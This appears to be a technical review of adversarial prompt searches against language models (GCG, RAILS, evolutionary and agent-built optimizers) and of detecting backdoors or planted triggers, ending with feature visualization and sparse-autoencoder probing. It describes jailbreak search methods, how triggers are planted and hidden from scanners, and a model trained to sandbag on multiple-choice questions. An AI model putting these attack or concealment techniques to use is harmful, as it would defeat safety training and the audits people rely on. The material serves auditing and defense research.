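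On a selected subset of the scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure pools the efforts of many people, so it is weak evidence of what one tester could do. Neither figure measures how well gradients work. The researchers also chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense and set no common limit on spending, so the results don't compare the methods on equal budgets. In the one case where they report results for both gradients and reinforcement learning on the same defense, the two did about equally well.

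Their advice still deserves some weight, because Carlini had used gradients to break image defenses in 2018 and would presumably have been glad to do the same with text.

### Taking the gradient away

A cleaner way to measure the value of a gradient is to remove it and keep the rest of the search the same. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) did this in *TROPT*, which compares fourteen search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method searched for a prompt that would make a model begin its answer with a set phrase, using at most about as much computation as one standard GCG run. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks.

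| Method | Shortlist of token swaps | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL, a variant of GCG | Gradient | About 3 |
| GCG | Gradient | About 4.5 |
| RAL, the gradient-free version of PAL | Random numbers in place of the gradient | About 5 |

In the statistical test, a difference of less than 1.48 ranks could be due to chance. PAL beat RAL by more than that, so the gradient helped, but RAL did about as well as standard GCG. The small details of candidate sampling that separate PAL from GCG mattered nearly as much as the gradient. Ranks do not measure how far apart the losses were, so the practical advantage could be large or small.

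RAL can do this well because the gradient only shortlists swaps. If many swaps would help, a random shortlist will contain some of them.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a more dramatic result for RAILS, a search that makes random token changes and keeps the candidate with the best score. RAILS uses the model's logits but not its gradients. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded in 90.2% of cases and GCG in 43.9%. But the GCG figure came from other researchers' experiments, and RAILS had advantages unrelated to gradients. It saved candidates from throughout the search, tried 100 of them on the model, and used a classifier to choose up to 20 for the final test.

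Nurlanov and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of GCG and RAILS without its extra features. Each method had 250,000 evaluations, twenty adjustable tokens and one final prompt. RAILS succeeded 42% of the time (±4 points) and GCG 45% (±5). Restoring the extra features raised RAILS to 80%, but GCG did not get the same help and might have gained as much from it.

So the methods tied in the controlled comparison, and most of the headline gain came from choosing better among prompts the search had already found. That choice matters because the loss measures only how likely the model is to begin its response with the target phrase. A model can begin that way and then behave well, so the prompt with the lowest loss does not always cause a failure.

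RAILS is easier to use than gradient methods when searching against several models with different vocabularies. A gradient refers to the tokens of a particular model, while RAILS only needs to score the same text on each model.

### Forcing random strings

Gradients help much more when the target is an arbitrary string. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to improve search algorithms and compared the results on a harmless task. Each search could adjust fifteen tokens and had to make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Every search had the same amount of computation, enough to run a 7-billion-parameter model on a text that short nearly 300,000 times.

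The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and scores of 33 older methods. In each of 100 rounds, it wrote a new method, tested it and looked at the result before trying again. For comparison, the researchers used a standard automatic tuner to try 100 settings of each of 25 of the best older methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. The following table gives the loss on new random strings, where lower is better.

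| Method | Uses gradients | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent-made method | Yes | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |
| Best tuned older method | Yes | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Tuned GCG | Yes | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Standard GCG | Yes | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Best gradient-free method | No | 10.76 | 8.66 | 10.51 |
| RAILS | No | 12.71 | 11.11 | 13.01 |

The algorithms average the loss over the ten target tokens, so a loss of 0.27 means the model typically gave each target token a probability of about 76%, and a loss of 2.24 means about 11%. A model that spread its probability evenly over 150,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.9, so on Qwen-2.5-7B the gradient-free searches ended not far from random guessing.

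The targets were different when RAILS tied with GCG on the same size of Llama 2 model, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Random swaps often help when the target is an ordinary opening phrase, because many prompts make such a phrase more likely. Far fewer prompts push a model toward ten unrelated tokens, so a good shortlist is valuable for those targets. This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison also puts RAILS at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it ranked too low to be among the methods the researchers tuned, and its candidate selection is little use when the only goal is a low loss.

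The agents' work produced large but uneven gains. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best agent-made method had a loss about ten times lower than the tuned older methods during development and about eight times lower on new strings. Averaged over five models, its advantage shrinks to about a quarter. On Llama 2 7B, tuned GCG beat it. On Gemma 2 2B, an untuned older method reached a loss of 0.27, while the best agent-made method in the table reached 1.41.

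Nearly all the improvement came from recombining known parts. The winning design blends tokens, as GBDA does, and sharpens each blend toward a single token as the model gets more of the target right. The sharpening comes from one published method, and the design's way of rescaling gradients inside the network comes from another. The agent then adjusted the settings of this combination over 46 versions. An agent running on a different model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination independently. The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a search that got stuck. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG and internet access, its best loss during development was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

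A published gradient method may perform far worse than the best possible gradient method. GBDA averaged 11.01 on this task, no better than the best gradient-free search, even though it blends tokens in much the same way as the winning design.

Each of these tests could also be solved without search, because a fifteen-token prompt has room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. GPT-5.5, another model that the researchers tried as an agent, was the only one to exploit this. It put the target into the starting prompt and reached a loss of 0.04 on new strings, lower than any of the search algorithms reached on Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers excluded this method because they wanted better optimizers. Still, it shows that the older methods had high losses because they searched poorly, not because there were no better prompts to find, and that understanding the task can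 help more than using gradients.

### Whether success falls with model size

Most of these experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and some evidence suggests that gradient searches do worse on larger ones. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters, and it succeeded less often as size increased. They suggest that a larger model's loss has a more complicated shape, with more places for a search to get stuck. But the three models came from different families, so differences in training could also explain the result.

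Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, avoided that problem by comparing three sizes of Qwen2.5. They measured how much computation an attack needed to succeed on half of its targets. From the 0.5-billion to the 7-billion-parameter model, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for prompt templates that people had written in advance.

Those ratios exaggerate the difference in difficulty. The largest model is about fifteen times the size of the smallest, so each GCG step takes about fifteen times as much compute even if the search is no harder. A template attack runs the tested model once per step and then has a separate model judge the answer. The compute used for judging does not depend on the tested model's size, so the total per step rises much less.

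Success after ten steps is easier to interpret. For GCG it fell from 99% on the smallest model to 81% on the middle one and 73% on the largest, while for templates it fell from 99% to 98% and 94%. So GCG did become less effective on larger models, at least in a short search. Ten steps of 128 candidates is only 1,280 prompts, about half a percent of a standard GCG run, and a longer search might have closed the gap.

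A model's training can matter more than its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model from successive stages of its training. GCG's success rate was 100% on the version without safety training, 31% after the first stage of further training, and 52% and 54% after the next two. In another pair of models, extra safety training reduced the success rate of prompts written by a language model from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested that model only with readable prompts would have thought it had become safer, so gradient searches are worth running even where other methods succeed more often overall.

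Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models without particular safety training were sometimes, but not always, more robust. Attacks succeeded steadily more often as the researchers used more computation for them. At the model sizes they studied, the attacker would be better off if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, though this advantage shrank as models grew. A search with a fixed amount of computation may therefore look worse on a large model because that amount is too small for it.

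### A comparison that would settle it

No experiment has compared the main kinds of search on current large models under equal conditions. The controlled tests of searches with and without gradients cover models of up to 26 billion parameters, and each test uses only one type of target. Anyone with a large open-weight model and enough computing power could run a better comparison.

The researchers would first need failures for which they already know a working prompt, which they would keep from the searchers. Brute-force search, as in the 2023 tests on GPT-2, can find such prompts for the less rare failures. For the rarest, researchers could train the model to give a particular response to a chosen phrase. The targets should range from broad ones, such as any reply in French, to one exact string, because how much gradients help seems to depend heavily on how narrow the target is.

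A fair comparison would give every method the same amount of computation, including backward passes, and the same number of final prompts. Each method would also need the same amount of tuning, because tuning alone cut GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26 in the Claudini tests. Human testers' work can't be measured as computation, but a shared dollar budget could cover both their wages and the cost of the computers.

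The most informative entry would be a pair like PAL and RAL, identical except that one uses random numbers where the other uses a gradient. If both found about the same share of the planted prompts, an auditor who could see only logits could search for prompts almost as well as one with gradients. If the gradient version found more of them for narrow targets or larger models, auditors without white-box access would be missing failures that the developer could find.

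## Does a prompt found by gradient reveal a hidden behavior?

A gradient search for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen output may find a different failure from the one the tester was worried about. Suppose somebody has secretly trained a model to print a harmful command whenever a user mentions a certain company. A search for that command may return twenty tokens of gibberish that produce it but never mention the company, so the tester still can't tell whether anybody planted a trigger.

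Forcing an output works without a planted trigger because there are far more prompts than short outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 twenty-token prompts but only about 3 × 10^22 five-token outputs, an average of about 4 × 10^67 prompts per output. Most prompts lead to ordinary text, so far fewer than average lead to an odd string. But even a trillionth of a trillionth of the average is more than 10^43 prompts. Planting ten triggers adds ten prompts and their close variants. Unless those are much easier to reach than the rest, a search that stops at its first success will almost certainly find a different prompt.

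### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A public contest in 2023 scored forcing and trigger recovery separately. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings, in each of two versions of the language model Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made the model write a damaging computer command.

Entrants received all 100 targets, the real triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the triggers were planted. They had to submit prompts for the other 80 targets, using at most two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger.

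Both scores used BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many words and short phrases two texts share. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a candidate's one-word to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference text, then

BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty lowers the score of a candidate shorter than the reference. The organizers scored forcing by running the model on each submitted prompt and comparing its output with the target. They scored trigger recovery, called recall, by finding the submitted prompt that best matched each real trigger and averaging the scores of those matches. A perfect entry would score 1 on both.

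Guessing does not score zero on recall, because unrelated sentences share common words. Take a simplified BLEU that uses only single words and pairs. If the real trigger is "the cat sat on the mat" and the guess is "the dog slept on the sofa", three of the guess's six words match and one of its five pairs does. The score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.32. Longer sequences rarely match by chance, which lowers the full score, but counting only the best of many guesses raises it. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the example triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17. They report these results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

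| Method | Produced the target | Matched the real triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team's GCG | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Standard GCG | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| UAT, an early trigger search | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| Random sentences | – | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning entry made the model produce nearly every target but recovered triggers no better than guessing. The other methods did worse than guessing, probably because gibberish shares fewer words with a real sentence than another real sentence does. Producing the targets did not require gradients either, since Maloyan and colleagues say that even simple evolutionary searches could do it.

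The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), say in their essay *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed GCG's loss, which normally weights every target token equally, to put most of the weight on the least likely one. They did this because a model that always picks its most likely token departs from the target output as soon as one target token is not the most likely.

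Better optimization did not help find the real triggers, because the search's scoring ranked other prompts above most of them. The team started GCG at known real triggers to see whether it would stay there. In the final version of the smaller model, it stayed at only about a third of them, and fifty steps cut the loss by about 30%. A search would therefore move away from most of the real triggers even if it landed on them. The team tried other scores that might favor the real triggers, but none worked.

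Planting the triggers did have some effect on the search. When it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, it often succeeded much faster, sometimes within three steps. The team guessed that the planted triggers had become connected inside the model but could not explain how.

Recall also measures only whether a prompt matches the trigger's wording. A prompt that set off the planted mechanism in different words would count as a miss, so the contest doesn't show how many of the winning prompts used that mechanism. It does show that nobody could recover the text of the triggers, even with advantages a real auditor would lack, such as the exact list of bad outputs. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, concludes that developers should prioritize controlling their training data. Maloyan also hypothesizes that the gap between forcing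 bad outputs and recovering triggers grows with model size.

Searching over activations can have the same problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues used gradients to find changes to a model's activations that made it give a known response, then looked at which labeled internal features those changes resembled. This worked on simple planted behaviors. For a model trained to refuse any request about fruit, the features were about fruit, even when the target response was only "I won't answer". They then trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but the features they resembled were unrelated to peanuts.

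### Looking for triggers that are too easy to find

Trigger inversion, which works backward from a model's behavior to a trigger, has a better record on classifiers. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran contests in its TrojAI program that tested it against other approaches. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, calls it "arguably the most successful approach".

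On an image classifier, a scanner can use gradients to design a patch that makes the network assign any picture to a chosen class. Such a patch often exists even in a network with no hidden behavior, so finding one is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, or if its patch shrinks much faster during the search. The other classes provide a baseline for that network, which is missing when the search is for a prompt that makes a language model produce one target string.

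PICCOLO, a scanner for text classifiers, uses blended words to find likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them tampered with, it rated a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one around 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reese and colleagues also describe two weaknesses. The first is that ordinary training can produce triggers that nobody planted, which they call natural trojans. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, for example, grass may be enough to make a network label a picture as a cow, and a scanner will then find an easy trigger. One remedy, Ex-Ray, checks whether a trigger's effect inside the network is just the ordinary difference between two classes. It raised the accuracy of one existing scanner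 by 17% to 41%. The second weakness is that an attacker can use a technique called GRASP to change how the model responds to inputs near the trigger, so that gradient searches miss the trigger but it still works.

BAIT, which won TrojAI's two language-model rounds, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger because language models have no short list of classes to compare. Once a model has learned a fixed bad reply, supplying the reply's first token tends to make the model produce the rest, whatever the user asked. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to ordinary prompts, and looks for a continuation that the model is almost certain to produce every time. This can expose a fixed reply, but not a behavior such as writing insecure code in many different ways. Despite BAIT's wins, Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem.

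### Triggers in a model's memorized training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that finds triggers without computing gradients. It relies on language models memorizing some of their training examples. If an attacker used examples to plant the behavior, the model may reproduce them, including the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write the rest under 510 different sampling settings. It then collects the pieces of text that recur in these outputs and scores each as a possible trigger, placing it in front of a few ordinary prompts and measuring three things:

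- how little the model's processing of the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, because the models tended to handle a trigger separately from the request
- how predictable the output becomes
- how far the output departs from what the model would otherwise have written

Finally, it tests the ten best candidates on other prompts. It flags the model for fixed replies if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly alike, and for insecure code if a candidate at least doubles the rate of security holes.

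Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on sleeper agents like Anthropic's, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected more fixed-reply models than BAIT did in the three model families where BAIT finished within a day.

Some of the triggers it found were quite unlike the real one, which was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. For two models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled piece of a question, and it produced the hostile reply every time. In the smallest model, a single token of the real trigger worked about half the time on average. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could set off planted behaviors. An auditor can therefore discover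 that a model has a trigger without finding the exact one, so detection is easier than the challenge's recall score suggests.

The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models. In two cases, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text that the scanner kept. In the other three, its best candidate was a fragment of the hostile reply itself.

These tests probably favored the scanner, because half the examples used to plant each behavior contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorize it. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert to identify their own models.

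Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether relying on memorization would uncover a trigger based on meaning. Their model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short outputs from the model without giving it a request. Only one related to the planted behavior, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the behavior. This suggests that triggers without a fixed wording leak much less, though the test covered only plain sampling and not Microsoft's whole scanner.

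### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method uses gradients, but to train a second model instead of searching for a prompt. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behavior only. An auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and scores each prompt x by how far their activations differ:

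s(x) = the sum over layers of ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of activations at a layer, and the bars mean the length of the difference between the two models' lists. A high score suggests the suspect model is doing something the clean model could not have learned from its training.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of its prompts met the trigger condition. In a model that gave the hostile reply to the deployment tag, phrases about being deployed scored highest, although none of them produced the reply. The method pointed to the subject of the trigger without forcing the output, the reverse of what happened in the 2023 challenge.

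The method worked to some degree on all eight models with planted backdoors. It gave a strong signal on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, where the group of multiple-choice prompts stood out by more than eleven standard deviations. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and it also weakened when the clean model came from a different family than the suspect model.

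An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. In the Voldemort model, even the mildest version of this training made the backdoor fail on more than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 9th or 31st, depending on the prompts used. That is a large loss of reliability for partial concealment, but the researchers tried it on only one backdoor.

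The method is limited when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no group of ordinary prompts is close to it in meaning. For two models that dropped their safeguards when a prompt ended in a secret string, the top groups were requests for dangerous help, which suggested tampering but did not reveal the string. The evidence is also limited because the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some, and because all the models had seven to nine billion parameters.

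### What an auditor can conclude

A prompt that makes a model produce a forbidden output proves that the model can produce it, and developers may need to fix that whether or not anyone planted the behavior. The prompt is stronger evidence of a hidden behavior if the same method rarely succeeds on clean models. If the method finds such a prompt for a fraction a of tampered models and a fraction c of clean ones, finding one multiplies the odds of tampering by a/c.

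A search that can force almost any short string succeeds about as often on clean models as on tampered ones, so its success is almost no evidence of tampering. Microsoft's scanner provides better evidence because it tests a small set of candidates drawn from the model's own output, few of which would change a clean model's behavior by chance. It detected 41 of 47 tampered models (87%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but a clean sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. Suppose one model in a hundred on a public site has a backdoor. A flagged model would then have only a 4% chance of having one if the false-alarm rate is 21%, and a 47% chance if the rate is 1%. Testing more clean models would therefore narrow the uncertainty about a flagged model more than testing more tampered ones would.

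An auditor with a forced prompt can make similar comparisons. If the prompt, or an equally short search, also produces the output on the model from before the suspicious training, a planted behavior is not needed to explain the output. If the prompt works only on the suspect model, and still works when attached to many unrelated requests, tampering becomes more likely. Neither test is conclusive, because innocent training also changes which prompts work.

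If an auditor thought a model had a 50% chance of containing a backdoor, a clean result from Microsoft's scanner would lower that to about 11%, but only for backdoors like those in its tests. The scanner's success rate on triggers based on meaning is unknown. The 2023 challenge gives even less reason to trust prompt searches, since the best entries did not recover the triggers even though the entrants knew they existed.

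## What do maximally activating inputs show?

Most of the trigger searches above aimed at the model's output. Activation maximization instead looks for the input that most strongly activates a part inside the network, to learn what that part detects. Researchers who use it on images usually call it feature visualization. If a(x) is the part's activation on an input x, the search maximizes

a(x) − λ · R(x)

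Here R(x) measures how unnatural the input is, and λ sets how heavily that counts. For an image, the tester starts from random noise and uses gradients to raise this score.

The search is useful to testers because it can construct inputs that the available data lacks and separate things that always occur together in that data. For example, if every photograph that excites a unit shows a boat on water, a tester cannot tell from the photographs whether the unit detects the boat or the water, but a search can produce an image with only one of them.

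### Why pictures need a penalty

Without a penalty, the search mostly produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples.

Suppose a unit's activation is 2f + 3n, where f is the share of the picture covered in fur and n the share covered in fine noise. Without a penalty, the search fills the whole picture with noise and reaches an activation of 3. With a penalty of 2n, noise adds only 1 to the score while fur still adds 2, so the search produces a picture of fur, with an activation of 2. The penalty makes this picture more informative, but the same penalty would mislead the tester about a unit that really detects fine patterns.

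Olah and colleagues describe three kinds of penalty or constraint. The first discourages sharp differences between neighboring pixels, which also suppresses genuine edges. The second shifts, rotates and rescales the picture slightly at each step, which favors patterns that still activate the network after these changes. The third restricts the search to pictures generated by a model trained on real images. This gives the most realistic results, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the model that generated the picture.

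A single picture can also show too little of what a unit responds to. For one unit, the search produced something like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues searched for several different pictures, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture. Another unit responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, so a unit doesn't necessarily represent a single thing.

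### Doubts about the pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such pictures help people predict what a network will do. Participants saw examples that excited a group of units strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. A second group, given only one example, scored 65% and 73%.

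So the synthetic pictures were useful, but less useful than photographs that anyone could find by running the network on a large collection. The test somewhat favored photographs, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. It also provides little evidence about the case that matters most to a tester, where the collection contains no good example.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that whoever builds a network can make its maximally activating inputs show almost anything. They added a small circuit that checks whether an input is a natural image or was produced by a visualization search. On natural images, a unit with this circuit responded to feathers as before, but a search for the input that activated it most produced a picture of a donut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only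 from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they made all 512 units of one layer yield nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. They did this by adding units that stay inactive on natural images and switch on only at the much higher activations a search reaches.

The same researchers then took a network that nobody had tampered with and compared its activations on real photographs of a class, such as cats, with its activations on synthetic pictures for that class. Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for synthetic cats were no more similar to those for real cats than the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. They concluded that such pictures do not explain how the network processes ordinary images.

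Geirhos and colleagues also proved that you can infer very little about a function's other values from where it is highest and lowest. The functions x and x⁵⁰, for inputs between 0 and 1, both have their minimum of 0 at 0 and their maximum of 1 at 1. At 0.9, the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.005. This is a serious problem for explaining a unit's everyday behavior, but less serious for finding failures, because an input that drives a unit to an extreme does so whether or not it is typical. However, an auditor who did not train the network has to worry about deliberate tampering, and they recommend using the pictures to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

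Researchers have since produced clearer pictures, partly by no longer maximizing activations. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that older methods still give repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their method adjusts a picture until the activations it causes have about the same distribution as those from real reference images. The results are easier to recognize, but the method needs suitable reference images, so it is less useful for finding something the data lacks.

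### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

With text, the search has to swap whole tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) for this purpose. They are the team that won the 2023 trojan contest. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), gives a prompt t the score

f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f is the activation of the chosen part. H is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token of the prompt, based on the tokens before it. Ordinary prose has a low H and gibberish a high one.

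Nobody knows in advance which λ will give the most informative prompt, so EPO uses several at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of twelve tokens, and assign eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped, for a total of 256.
4. Run the model on all the variants, and keep the best one for each value of λ.
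5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, throw away all but one prompt and continue from that one, which helps the search when it is stuck.

One run tries 76,800 prompts, which took about 200 seconds on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. It produces prompts that range from fairly readable ones with modest activations to gibberish with high activations.

For one unit near the start of the model, EPO found a prompt with an activation of 2.59 and an H of 4.4, and a gibberish prompt with an activation of 6.71 and an H of 12.0. If λ is 0.1, they score 2.15 and 5.51, so the gibberish ranks higher. If λ is 1, they score −1.8 and −5.3, so the more readable prompt ranks higher. Twelve-token pieces of the model's training text have an average H of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so only the first prompt resembles that text.

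Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times on another unit. It responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and also to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations like "ie for example" activated it especially strongly. Finding such combinations in ordinary text would require a very large collection, and some might never occur. At an H of 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training text.

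The unit also shows how the highest activations can mislead. Activations above 5 came almost only from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. The search was also unreliable, as the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2.

EPO's advantage over ordinary text also depends on allowing strange prompts. In another test, the researchers looked for text that moved the model's activations as far as possible along randomly chosen directions. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens when any prompt was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when H had to stay below 6.

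### Features from sparse autoencoders

Because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, researchers now usually search for inputs that excite the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild a language model's activations at one layer from a long list of directions. If h is the vector of activations, the rebuilt version is

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

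where b is a constant vector and each d is a direction. Training makes nearly all the z values zero for any given token, so a few directions have to account for most of what the model represents there. Each direction is called a feature, and its z is the feature's activation. Ideally a feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as text about magnets. One public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features, and a website called Neuronpedia lists the text that excites each one most, with an automatically written description.

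*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) provides 715 tasks for comparing searches. In 205 of them, the search has to activate a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. In another 500, it has to change one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different word later. The last ten involve models with planted triggers.

The researchers tested two additions to EPO. One periodically has GPT-4o rewrite the prompts in more natural language. The other keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and has a second language model fill in most of the rest. They also showed GPT-4o the feature's description and the strongest known examples, then asked it to write prompts without any search. The following table shows how often each method beat the strongest examples from ordinary text on Gemma's features, counting only prompts with an H between 3 and 9.

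| Method | Uses gradients | Beat the strongest ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| EPO with tokens filled in | Yes | 97% |
| EPO | Yes | 95% |
| EPO with rewriting | Yes | 95% |
| GCG | Yes | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | No | 17% |

Synthetic prompts can therefore activate most features more strongly than the best examples people have collected, but they may not be very natural. An H of 9 is nearly five standard deviations above the average Thompson and colleagues measured, although they used a different model and shorter texts. Graham and colleagues also report that EPO's prompts averaged about three times the highest recorded activation. That average is less trustworthy than the win rates, because one piece of ordinary text in the same results scored 35 times the recorded maximum.

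EPO's prompts also showed that some impressions of features were wrong. One feature mostly responded to the number "1". Neuronpedia's description of it was misleading, and the prompts that GPT-4o wrote from that description hardly excited the feature. EPO excited another feature more with famous people from the past, although the known examples had suggested that it responded to recent celebrities.

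In the story tasks, the search often took shortcuts. One story needed a change that would make "rash", meaning hasty, a likely description of a politician's healthcare plan. EPO instead wrote a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which suggested the skin condition. In eight of twenty sampled stories, it inserted the target word itself.

### Combining gradients with the model's own predictions

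Cardoso and colleagues compared four search methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. Their own method, ADAPT, first builds prompts without gradients, adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping the prompts that activate the feature most. It then improves these prompts by swapping tokens, using both gradients and the model's predictions to choose the swaps. During this stage it keeps three groups of prompts separate, so that variants of one early success don't displace all the others.

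ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features, EPO on 79%, and BEAST, which searches without gradients, on 84%. BEAST and EPO were nearly even. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps explain why a mixture worked well. EPO was limited to about 9,600 candidate prompts per feature, compared with 76,800 in its original tests, so the comparison mainly shows which methods work quickly.

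Penalizing unnatural inputs mattered less for text than it does for images. When the researchers added a fluency penalty to GCG, stronger penalties lowered the activations. Three people, one of them an author, rated how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature detects, and a moderate penalty made no noticeable difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.65, and most prompts that produced higher activations than the best ordinary text were easy to interpret. Perhaps text needs less of a penalty because each token, unlike a pixel, is already recognizable by itself as a piece of language.

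### From an active feature to a failure

A prompt that strongly activates a feature shows what the feature responds to, which may have little to do with how the feature affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately in Gemma 2 models and found that features rarely scored high on both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but increasing its activation had no useful effect, and eventually the model broke down and repeated "school". Another made the model write about hair, although the text that activated it most had nothing to do with hair. Features that mainly reflected the input were common in the first half of the network, and those that mainly affected the output were common in the last third.

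Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, found a similar gap when they asked AI agents to pick the best feature for each of twenty concepts. The agents could write texts and see which of 131,072 features responded. On a 100-point measure of how well the chosen features distinguished texts about the concept from other texts, the best agent scored 92.9 and features chosen by experts scored 98.9. A second test added each feature's direction to the model's activations and measured how far the output moved toward the concept. On this test, the best agent scored 31.5 and the expert features scored 57.8. The agents could not run the second test during their search, and some of the expert features came from a public list of features known to steer the model, so the result is better evidence of the limits of activation data than of the agents' ability.

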